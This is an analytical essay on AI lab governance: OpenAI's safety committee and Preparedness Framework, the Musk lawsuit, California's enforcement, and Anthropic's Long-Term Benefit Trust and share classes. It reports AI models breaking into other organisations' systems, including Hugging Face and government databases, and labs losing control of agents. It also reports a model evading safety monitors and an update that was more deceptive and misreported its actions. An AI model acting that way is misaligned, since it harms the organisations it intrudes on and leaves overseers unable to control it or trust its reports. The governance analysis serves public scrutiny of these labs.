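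OpenAI's governance was not solely to blame for the incident. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though it calls OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. Anthropic has a different kind of mission guardian, and Meta is an ordinary company controlled by its founder, but neither arrangement prevented the problem.

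In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. It also began requiring monitoring of all training and tests in which its most capable models use software tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI said the work caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

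The mission-only rule is meant to encourage measures like these, although OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to avoid a second break-in. The company promised clearer rules about who can stop a training run and who can approve a restart. The committee would be a natural choice to approve restarts after a major incident, but OpenAI does not give it that role in its account.

The committee may also have lost some of the expertise it relied on. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Kolter had testified two months earlier that the team was responsible for the Preparedness Framework.

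### No written safeguards for a "Critical" model

The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, the highest of which is "Critical". OpenAI last updated it in April 2025 and said it would review it at least once a year. OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need because it planned to update the framework again before any model reached that level.

A model reached that level before OpenAI made the update. On August 7, 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and had paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI promised to revise the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*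 (2026) announced that the model was Critical. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and it launched GPT-6 Astra two days after the announcement.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had still not revised the framework when it gave Astra this rating, so it was improvising safeguards it should have set in advance. One reasonable defence is that nobody could have written detailed rules in 2025 for abilities that no model yet had, and that OpenAI did delay Astra while it strengthened its protections. It also tested Astra on the hardest tasks from the hacking test that had led to the break-in. The previous model, with its production safeguards off, had tried to attack off-limits targets in 56 percent of trials, and Astra never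 did.

Safety rules are most useful when a company writes them before it has a product ready to release. By the end of August, OpenAI had a model it wanted to sell but no written standard for deciding whether the model was safe, so it set the standard and applied it at almost the same time. The lack of rules also made the committee's job harder, because directors can more easily insist on a safeguard the company has already promised than on one they have to propose themselves just before a launch.

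The SSC's directors had reason to ask questions about Astra. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than the previous model's, and that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI had just made those monitors a central part of its response to the Hugging Face incident. It argued that Astra was better behaved overall and that the evasion happened mostly in tests where people had told it to evade. A careful director could have accepted that argument or asked for more time. Neither of OpenAI's September announcements mentions the SSC, so the public doesn't know whether any director asked for a delay.

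The committee may share responsibility for the gaps in the Preparedness Framework. When the committee became independent in 2024, OpenAI said the committee would approve a new, integrated safety framework for model launches. If that framework became the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the committee approved a document with no safeguards for Critical models and then let 16 months pass without an update.

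In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and a European code of practice. Under SB 53, OpenAI can face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of this framework. Not For Private Gain argues that the document leaves out several of the older framework's commitments, such as stopping further development of a model that becomes Critical. The new framework also applies mainly to models that people outside the company use, so it would have done little about the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. The SSC may be the most important check on whether OpenAI keeps its broader promises, because it can enforce them without showing that the company has broken the law.

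### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had launched less than four weeks earlier. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the update "didn't quite meet the bar". The update was more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026) added that the update was reportedly more deceptive than its predecessor and failed to tell people what it had or had not done.

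NPR described the decision as a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had "chosen not to release" the model. None of these reports identifies who made the final decision or mentions the SSC. The committee might have demanded the decision, agreed to it, or learned of it after management had withdrawn the model.

Management probably made the decision. The concerns came from researchers, a senior manager explained them, and the framework leaves such decisions to the company's leaders. OpenAI had also been quick to mention the committee's oversight in July. If the committee had stopped a launch, OpenAI would have had good reason to mention it again, since critics were asking for that kind of evidence. This is only an inference, because Kolter has been unwilling to discuss particular releases and the committee may prefer to work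 privately.

If management did act on its own, the decision is an encouraging sign about OpenAI's safety culture but not evidence about nonprofit control, because an ordinary company can also withdraw a product that its engineers distrust. The committee's powers are needed when managers want to release a model that they should not release.

The decision was visible and somewhat embarrassing because it came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, but it probably didn't cost the company much. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and it had recently admitted that its agents had entered government websites without permission, so a more deceptive model would have been hard to launch. OpenAI also soon resumed releasing models. Its *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on November 5, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in the middle of that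 month, after customers had waited about seven weeks for the next version of Astra.

### Part-time directors and the company's staff

Critics doubt that a few part-time directors can oversee a company this large, especially since the Foundation has no known oversight staff. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, counting the disputed preparedness team. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the earlier teams' research.

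The committee depends on the people it oversees for nearly all its information. This is a bigger problem than its members being part-time, as outside directors of most companies are. The dependence is manageable at a release review, because the company has to present its evidence and the committee can refuse to finish until it is satisfied. Kolter's testimony suggests that it has done this many times. During research there may be no review, and the committee has to rely on someone in the company to recognise a problem and report it, which does not seem to have happened in May and June 2026.

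A small staff that reported to the committee and could read the company's incident records would reduce this dependence, although it might also have missed the significance of one agent's messages in May. The Foundation could set up such a staff without new legal powers, because it can already call on the company's employees and services. If the committee still has no staff of its own, the Foundation's directors have not insisted on one.

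With Christiano, the committee has two members who owe no duty to the company's stockholders. If all four members from 2024 remain, the committee now has five members, three of whom also sit on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano would then need at least one of those three to vote with them for a majority to halt a release.

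## Musk v. OpenAI and who can enforce a charity's mission

In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Zico Kolter testified about the committee's requests for delay. Musk accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. A federal court in Oakland, California, tried the case over three weeks in spring 2026, and Musk lost on May 18 because he had sued too late. The court never decided the main question of whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission.

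### The claims and the defence

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and sued in August 2024. His central claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone hands over property for a charitable purpose, and the holder must then use it for that purpose. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the court had to consider whether Altman's and Brockman's early communications with Musk had created such a trust, and then whether the two men had violated it.

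Musk also claimed unjust enrichment, alleging that Altman and Brockman had profited at the charity's expense. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk accused Microsoft of aiding the breach by investing $10 billion in 2023.

Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. The comparison describes OpenAI's finances better than its governance, because the charity still appoints the company's directors.

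Musk asked for $150 billion, which would have gone to charity. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board and unwind the for-profit structure. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what Musk had given.

OpenAI argued that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this. Its lawyers said that his donations came with "no strings attached", as The Decoder (2026) put it, and that he sued only after failing to get control of OpenAI and founding a competitor, xAI. Molo's best document was a journal in which Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. The entry is embarrassing, but it is mostly about how to treat a co-founder, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI had made a binding promise to a donor.

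### A verdict about timing

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and answered only the first question on the verdict form, finding that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 5, 2021, August 5, 2022, and November 14, 2021. OpenAI had to show that any harm came before those dates, and it noted that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI says it replaced the caps in October 2025, more than a year after he sued. Before the trial, the judge had twice refused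 to dismiss the case as filed too late, because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

The jurors accepted OpenAI's timeline, which helps its argument that Musk had long known where the company was heading, but they made no finding on whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, call such a verdict "a statement about timing, not purpose". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, was therefore wrong to call the verdict "a substantive one", and Musk was wrong to write that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity.

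Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, because the ruling set a precedent "to loot charities" (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. His chances look poor, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact and Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for this finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse Law's *He Took Too Long*, also thought a successful appeal unlikely. Murray and Andhov expect the appeal to be decided on a narrow point, perhaps the date by which a reasonable person in Musk's position should have realised that OpenAI had changed. If he won on that point, he would probably still need another hearing on the mission itself.

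### Why so few people can sue

Apart from attorneys general, only a few people can sue over a charity's mission, such as its directors and sometimes its donors. California's attorney general can also let a private person, called a relator, sue on the public's behalf. Musk and Shivon Zilis, the former OpenAI director, applied for that status. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office refused them in April 2025, as OpenAI told the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The office did not see how Musk's action served the public interest (Mathew, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2025). Musk asked again, and in June the office told him there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration" (MLex, *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*, 2025).

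Musk therefore went to trial on the basis of his own donations. He lost because he sued too late, so the verdict gives other donors little guidance on whether they could bring a similar case.

Musk's lawsuit illustrates why the law prevents most people from suing over a charity's purpose. If anyone could sue, rivals could use lawsuits to obstruct any charity that got in their way. Musk owned a competitor and had tried to buy OpenAI. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) called his offer a "fake takeover bid" and asked the court to stop his attacks.

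The case also shows that the public sees less evidence under that rule. The two attorneys general investigated OpenAI for many months and published very little of what they saw. Murray and Andhov rightly conclude that private individuals are hard to rely on as enforcers, but Musk's suit put Altman, Mira Murati and the former directors under oath in public. It also produced Brockman's journal and the only known testimony about the safety committee's requests for delay.

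Directors are better placed than donors to notice that a charity is drifting from its mission, and they can sue while in office. But a director who objects strongly enough to go to court will often have already left the board or lost the argument, as Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had by the end of November 2023. Most of the Foundation's current directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be suing over decisions they helped make.

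### What California can do under the memorandum

Before the 2025 agreements, it was unclear how far California's authority over a Delaware charity extended. The nonprofits and labour leaders who petitioned Bonta in April 2025 argued in their *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* that OpenAI had built up its assets in California and had almost no contact with Delaware. OpenAI (2025) hinted at disagreement in its reply by referring to the "purported inapplicability" of the principle that a corporation's home state governs its internal affairs.

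The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General that October settled much of this. It describes the attorney general's supervisory powers as covering out-of-state nonprofits such as OpenAI's, although Delaware law still defines the directors' duties. Both sides agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would resolve disputes, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Bonta can therefore ask a judge to enforce a term without first having to establish jurisdiction. The memorandum sets no fines, so he would probably have to seek a court order requiring OpenAI to comply.

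California agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had given it accurate information and left out no material facts. The state said it was relying "solely" on that information and on OpenAI's promises, and reserved all its rights. If it later found that OpenAI had misled it, it could argue that the agreement no longer held. But investors have since committed more than $100 billion to the restructured company, and a judge would be very reluctant to undo the deal. The condition is therefore more useful for deterring lies than for reversing the restructuring. The state also depended on OpenAI for its facts, much as the 2023 directors had depended on Altman.

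The Foundation pays for the state's experts only when they review a transaction that requires 21 days' notice, and a model release does not require such notice. To find out whether a new model was dangerous, Bonta's office would have to find and pay for its own experts.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

By early September 2026, Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, which he announced in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco.

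The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In other incidents, according to the complaint, agents got into foreign government databases of health information and gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. No court has yet tested these allegations.

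Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. In the memorandum, OpenAI had promised to give his office timely information about its operations. If the accusation is true, the state could not get the information it needed through regular meetings with OpenAI's staff or through subpoenas when something went wrong.

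The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and its title page cites no charity law. Bonta could have brought much the same case against a company with no nonprofit above it. He may have chosen these laws because they let him seek penalties for misleading the public without first proving what a charity's mission required. As a result, though, the case may end, like Musk's, without a ruling on whether the Foundation's directors did their duty. Naming the Foundation as a defendant at least makes it harder for the charity to treat safety as solely the company's responsibility.

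Other officials have also turned to consumer protection law. The Florida Attorney General named the Foundation in a June 2026 suit. In August, the Alabama Attorney General issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) as part of an investigation into deceptive trade practices. In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

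### Leaders' stakes in OpenAI's business partners

The trial revealed how much OpenAI's leaders have invested in companies that do business with it. The *OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's stakes at more than $2 billion across roughly nine such companies. About $1.7 billion of this is in Helion, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own equity in the chip company Cerebras.

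Altman reportedly has no equity in OpenAI, which ought to make a costly delay easier for him to accept. His outside investments weaken that advantage. OpenAI's chip and electricity suppliers earn more when it expands quickly, so someone who owns part of a supplier has a reason to prefer speed.

EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of nonprofits, called the Cerebras holdings "evidence of self-dealing" in a letter to Bonta's office. According to ArcaMax, the coalition argued that OpenAI's contract with Cerebras should have gone through California's legal procedure for approving deals in which a charity's directors have a material interest. That procedure may not cover a contract signed by the for-profit company. Investing in a supplier is also not improper in itself if the investor discloses the stake and stays out of the decision, as Altman and Brockman did when OpenAI considered its deal with Helion.

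The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public. The SEC may be the most effective of these bodies, because a company has to meet its disclosure requirements before going public. But its mandate is to protect investors, so it can make OpenAI disclose a conflict of interest, not decide whether the conflict harms the charity's mission.

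### Can a state supervise a release decision?

There are good reasons to doubt it. OpenAI finished and launched GPT-6 Astra in the four months between the Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit. The memorandum doesn't require the company to tell the state before releasing a model, and lawyers who specialise in charities and consumer protection are not equipped to judge one.

Attorneys general are also politicians with other interests. California's memorandum opens with OpenAI's jobs, tax revenue and "over a billion dollars" a year in benefits to the state's economy, and its first term is a promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters there. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists that promise among the concessions Bonta obtained. An official who wants a company to stay may hesitate to act against it, while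 one who is seeking votes may attack an unpopular company over the wrong issue. Wanting to keep OpenAI in California did not stop Bonta from suing it a year later.

The reply is that the threat of a lawsuit alone has already worked once, when OpenAI talked with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and then dropped its 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control.

The states would find it hard to repeat that success with a model release. Bonta's office spent a year and a half investigating the restructuring, but the slow pace did little damage because OpenAI had a strong reason to settle the states' objections before closing the deal. OpenAI doesn't need that clearance to release a model, and once customers are using the model, a court can do little about harm it has already caused. The states are therefore much better at protecting the charity's power over the company than at influencing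 how the charity uses that power.

California's lawsuit could change this somewhat, because Bonta is asking for an injunction as well as penalties. A judge could, for example, order OpenAI to monitor its most dangerous experiments, and the order would apply to every later model without an official having to approve each one. OpenAI will presumably fight such an order, and the case could easily last through several generations of its models.

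## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a single share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The share has no economic value, and the trust neither owns the company nor has a claim on its profits. California's power over OpenAI depends largely on the charity at the top of that company, and Anthropic has no such charity.

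The trust therefore avoids the conflict of interest that the OpenAI Foundation's stake creates. But to stop a dangerous decision, its trustees still have to learn about it in time and get the directors to change it, and others may be able to overrule the trustees.

### The 2023 design

The investment documents for Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. The company then reworked the design with outside lawyers and set up the trust when it closed its Series C funding round.

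As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search:

- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation
- Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action
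- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board three years later

According to Morley and colleagues, the trust would first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised the trust a board majority within four years, whether or not it reached those milestones. Anthropic also gave investors from the Series C round onward their own board seat. The company must notify the trust before taking certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business.

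Anthropic justified the trust by pointing to externalities, the costs or benefits of a transaction for people outside it. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public can't, and Anthropic expected AI's effects on the public to be unusually large. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), but that status doesn't make its directors answerable to the public, so the company wanted some of them to answer to "a different kind of stockholder".

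Anthropic expected the trust to intervene in extreme events, not in everyday decisions, where it thought safety and commercial success usually went together. For example, the trust could give the company's leaders good reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than prioritize being first to market. If this works, directors will behave differently simply because they know who elects them, and outsiders may never see the trust act.

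### A majority for about a month

Anthropic's board now has seven seats. The trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trust filled the fourth seat on April 14 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's other three appointees were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and software entrepreneur Jay Kreps.

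Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on October 7, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described the board. The board then had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders: the co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, who held the investors' seat. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have made the decision if the board had split along those lines over a release.

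The trust gained its board majority well within the promised four years, lost it about a month later and did not regain it for at least four more months. The trustees were responsible for finding a replacement. They may have had good reasons to take their time, since a director of a company like Anthropic needs to be capable and free of conflicts, but a vacancy weakens the trust more than anyone else.

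Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If that approval has to come from outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority.

### Turnover among the trustees

Shah is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Anthropic said the remaining trustees would elect replacements "in due course", according to a notice reproduced in the discussion of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the website AI Lab Watch.

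In January 2026 Anthropic announced another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. He left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, which again reduced the trust to three people. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Christopher Stubbs filled one of the two empty seats in October. The other members are Shah; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, who joined in the summer. One seat was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

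Cuéllar's move exposes a gap in the independence rules. Trustees may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, but the company can evidently offer them a senior job afterwards. There is no evidence that this prospect influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. But a trustee who might want to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. A waiting period of a year or two between the roles would remove most of that incentive.

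Serving trustees elect new ones by majority vote and can renew their own annual terms without limit. When there were only three trustees, two may have been enough to decide who joined. The trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, so management can object to a candidate before the vote, though the notice requirement doesn't give it a veto.

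The trust's expertise has also changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair for a group drawn from global health, national security, economics and physics. Trustees choose directors and do not evaluate models, so general good judgement may matter more than technical knowledge. But since Christiano left, the trust has been less able to tell whether the directors it elects are asking the right technical questions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, quotes Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, who called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

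### Five classes of stock

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026. It priced the shares at $83 on November 18, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Before the sale, the company reorganised its stock into five classes, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
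| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One vote per share, but together never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
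| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept the same classes of stock but changed the timing so that the employees' stock would exist immediately before the offering was completed. Anthropic's Class N stock is unrelated to OpenAI's.

The largest change was the Class F share, which keeps 50.1 percent of the general vote with the founders however many shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. At the offering price, each founder's Class A stake was worth about $20 billion, and the seven founders together owned roughly a tenth of the company.

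Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity in the company. The pledge reduces their personal interest in a high share price but does not remove it. Founders can also have an unselfish reason to want a high share price, as the OpenAI Foundation's directors can, because a fall would leave less money for the causes they support.

Most of the power the founders gained came from investors. Before the listing, investors in Anthropic's preferred stock had their own director. The founders' share now decides the election of all three directors the trust does not choose, so outside investors have no guaranteed seat. Amazon and Google owned 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company after the offering, but both hold Class N stock, which they can't vote. According to the filing, buyers of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

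The trust kept its four seats, but seven people, including the chief executive and the president, now hold a permanent majority in the general vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes the filing's explanation that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This may be true, but the 2023 design was based on the assumption that the company's leaders would sometimes need somebody else to hold them to the mission.

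### How a dispute over a release would play out

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a powerful model next month, and the trustees think it is too dangerous. All seven board seats are filled.

The trustees can't forbid the release. According to Popular AI, the filing states that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, says that the trust can block important decisions, but Anthropic's and Morley's descriptions of its rights mention only advance notice. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a majority of its shares changes hands. An ordinary product launch may not require notice, so the trustees might depend on management or a director to tell them about it.

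Once they know, the trustees can advise the company's leaders and talk to the four directors they elected. Those four can outvote the other three to order a delay and, if necessary, replace the chief executive, whom the board appoints and oversees. If the four support the release, the trustees can remove them and elect others. As with Holder A in the earlier example, this control is indirect and may come too late. With four trustees serving, the trust could also split two against two and do nothing.

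The founders could respond by choosing the other three directors, but three can't outvote a united group of four. They could also try to overrule the trust, but on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, they would need the employees' support. Both sides would then compete for that support, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. Anthropic's employees might be more open to an argument about safety than OpenAI's were, but many of them presumably own stock and would lose money if a delay hurt the company.

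Investors would have little formal say. Owners of Class A stock can't outvote the founders, and the largest partners have no votes, though they do have contracts. Zinner reports that these give Anthropic's suppliers rights over when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. He has no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company. Anthropic owed about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, mostly for computing. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, so it could probably survive a delay of several months. But its total commitments come to roughly $900 billion, and it can't keep paying them for long without rapidly growing revenue.

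If instead the founders and the trust both want to delay a model and investors object, the investors will lose, because the founders and the trust together choose every director. The structure protects a cautious chief executive from investors very well, but it protects against an incautious one only if the trustees are willing to act.

If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. In a general vote where 70 percent of Class A votes go one way, 70 percent of Class F votes do too. Public investors would then decide the outcome, but only on general matters and the three seats that the trust does not fill.

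### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL. If loops is right that the trust elected Liddell, the trust can remove both members. They are also the directors best placed to tell the trustees about a problem with a model, so the committee is the trust's most direct connection to decisions about safety.

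Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, it is not known to have the power to stop a release. Neither Narasimhan nor Liddell is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan has long experience in an industry that must test its products for safety before selling them. That could be useful to a committee whose main job is to judge whether the company's tests are good enough.

It isn't clear whether a release has to go to Anthropic's board. Stokel-Walker writes that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Frazier told him he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. The board can take up any decision it wants, but a rule that automatically sent it the most dangerous models would be safer than relying on directors to ask.

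### Who can change or end the trust

Accounts of how the trust can be changed differ, partly because they describe different documents. In 2023 Anthropic said it expected most changes to come from an agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It also described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

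Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that uses an AI model to check its facts, gives figures from an older version of Anthropic's certificate. One route to an amendment required 75 percent of the voting power at first and 85 percent later. An alternative route required, among other things, 75 percent of the founders' voting stock. Some of the site's dates are uncertain, so the figures are only a rough guide. At the 85 percent threshold, stockholders with slightly more than 15 percent of the votes could have protected the trust from an amendment by that route.

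The law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter say that a supermajority of investors can end the trust. Their claim is consistent with what Anthropic said in 2023. Gioino (2026) covered a similar argument from Harvard Law in June, before the listing, in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

However, loops read the certificate that Anthropic had amended in September 2026 and found no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. The trust's share could become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes consented. loops concludes that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. This does not contradict Fried and Reiter, because the power could remain in the agreement even if it is no longer in the certificate.

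The filing for the listing describes a third version. Mowshowitz reads it as letting the founders "with the employees" overrule the trust. The employees' Class E stock has no economic value and carries votes only on limited matters, so it makes most sense as part of such a rule. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, and Popular AI says it carries votes on specified protections.

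Mowshowitz's version probably applies now, because it is the only one based on the structure that Anthropic adopted for the listing. That structure also rules out the simplest form of the claim that investors can end the trust. All the Class A shares together carry 49.9 percent of the general vote, so they cannot reach a majority, let alone a supermajority, without the founders' share. They can do so only if the founders deadlock, because the founders' share then follows the Class A vote.

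It is much less certain how many employees would have to agree. The filing's cover states only that Class E stock votes on "certain limited matters". The threshold matters because a bare majority of staff would be fairly easy to assemble during a crisis, while 85 percent would be much harder. Still, more than 85 percent of OpenAI's staff backed Altman in 2023.

### When most of the founders have left

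The founders' share ends once fewer than three of the seven have been in their jointly owned company for 90 days in a row. Until then, a founder can keep a say in how that company votes even after giving away 98 percent of their stock. The trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually, though the founders largely run it now.

After the founders' share has gone, Class A stockholders will control the election of the other three directors. The board will also split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. Companies once used staggered boards like this mainly to resist hostile takeovers. Anthropic's would slow any investor trying to replace the three directors the trust doesn't control, and no such investor could win a majority of the board while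 the trust kept its four seats.

Investors might then have a better chance of changing the trust. The founders' 50.1 percent would no longer block them, so if any rule still allowed a supermajority of stockholders to amend the trust, public investors could in principle reach that supermajority.

KSL reports that Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust's share, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That probably leaves little more than a PBC's ordinary balancing duty, which would be a weak substitute for the trust.

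### Is the trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that the trust may be powerless because its detailed terms were unpublished, stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" it, and Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If trustees know they will lose a serious dispute, they may never start one, and the company can still cite them as proof of its good intentions.

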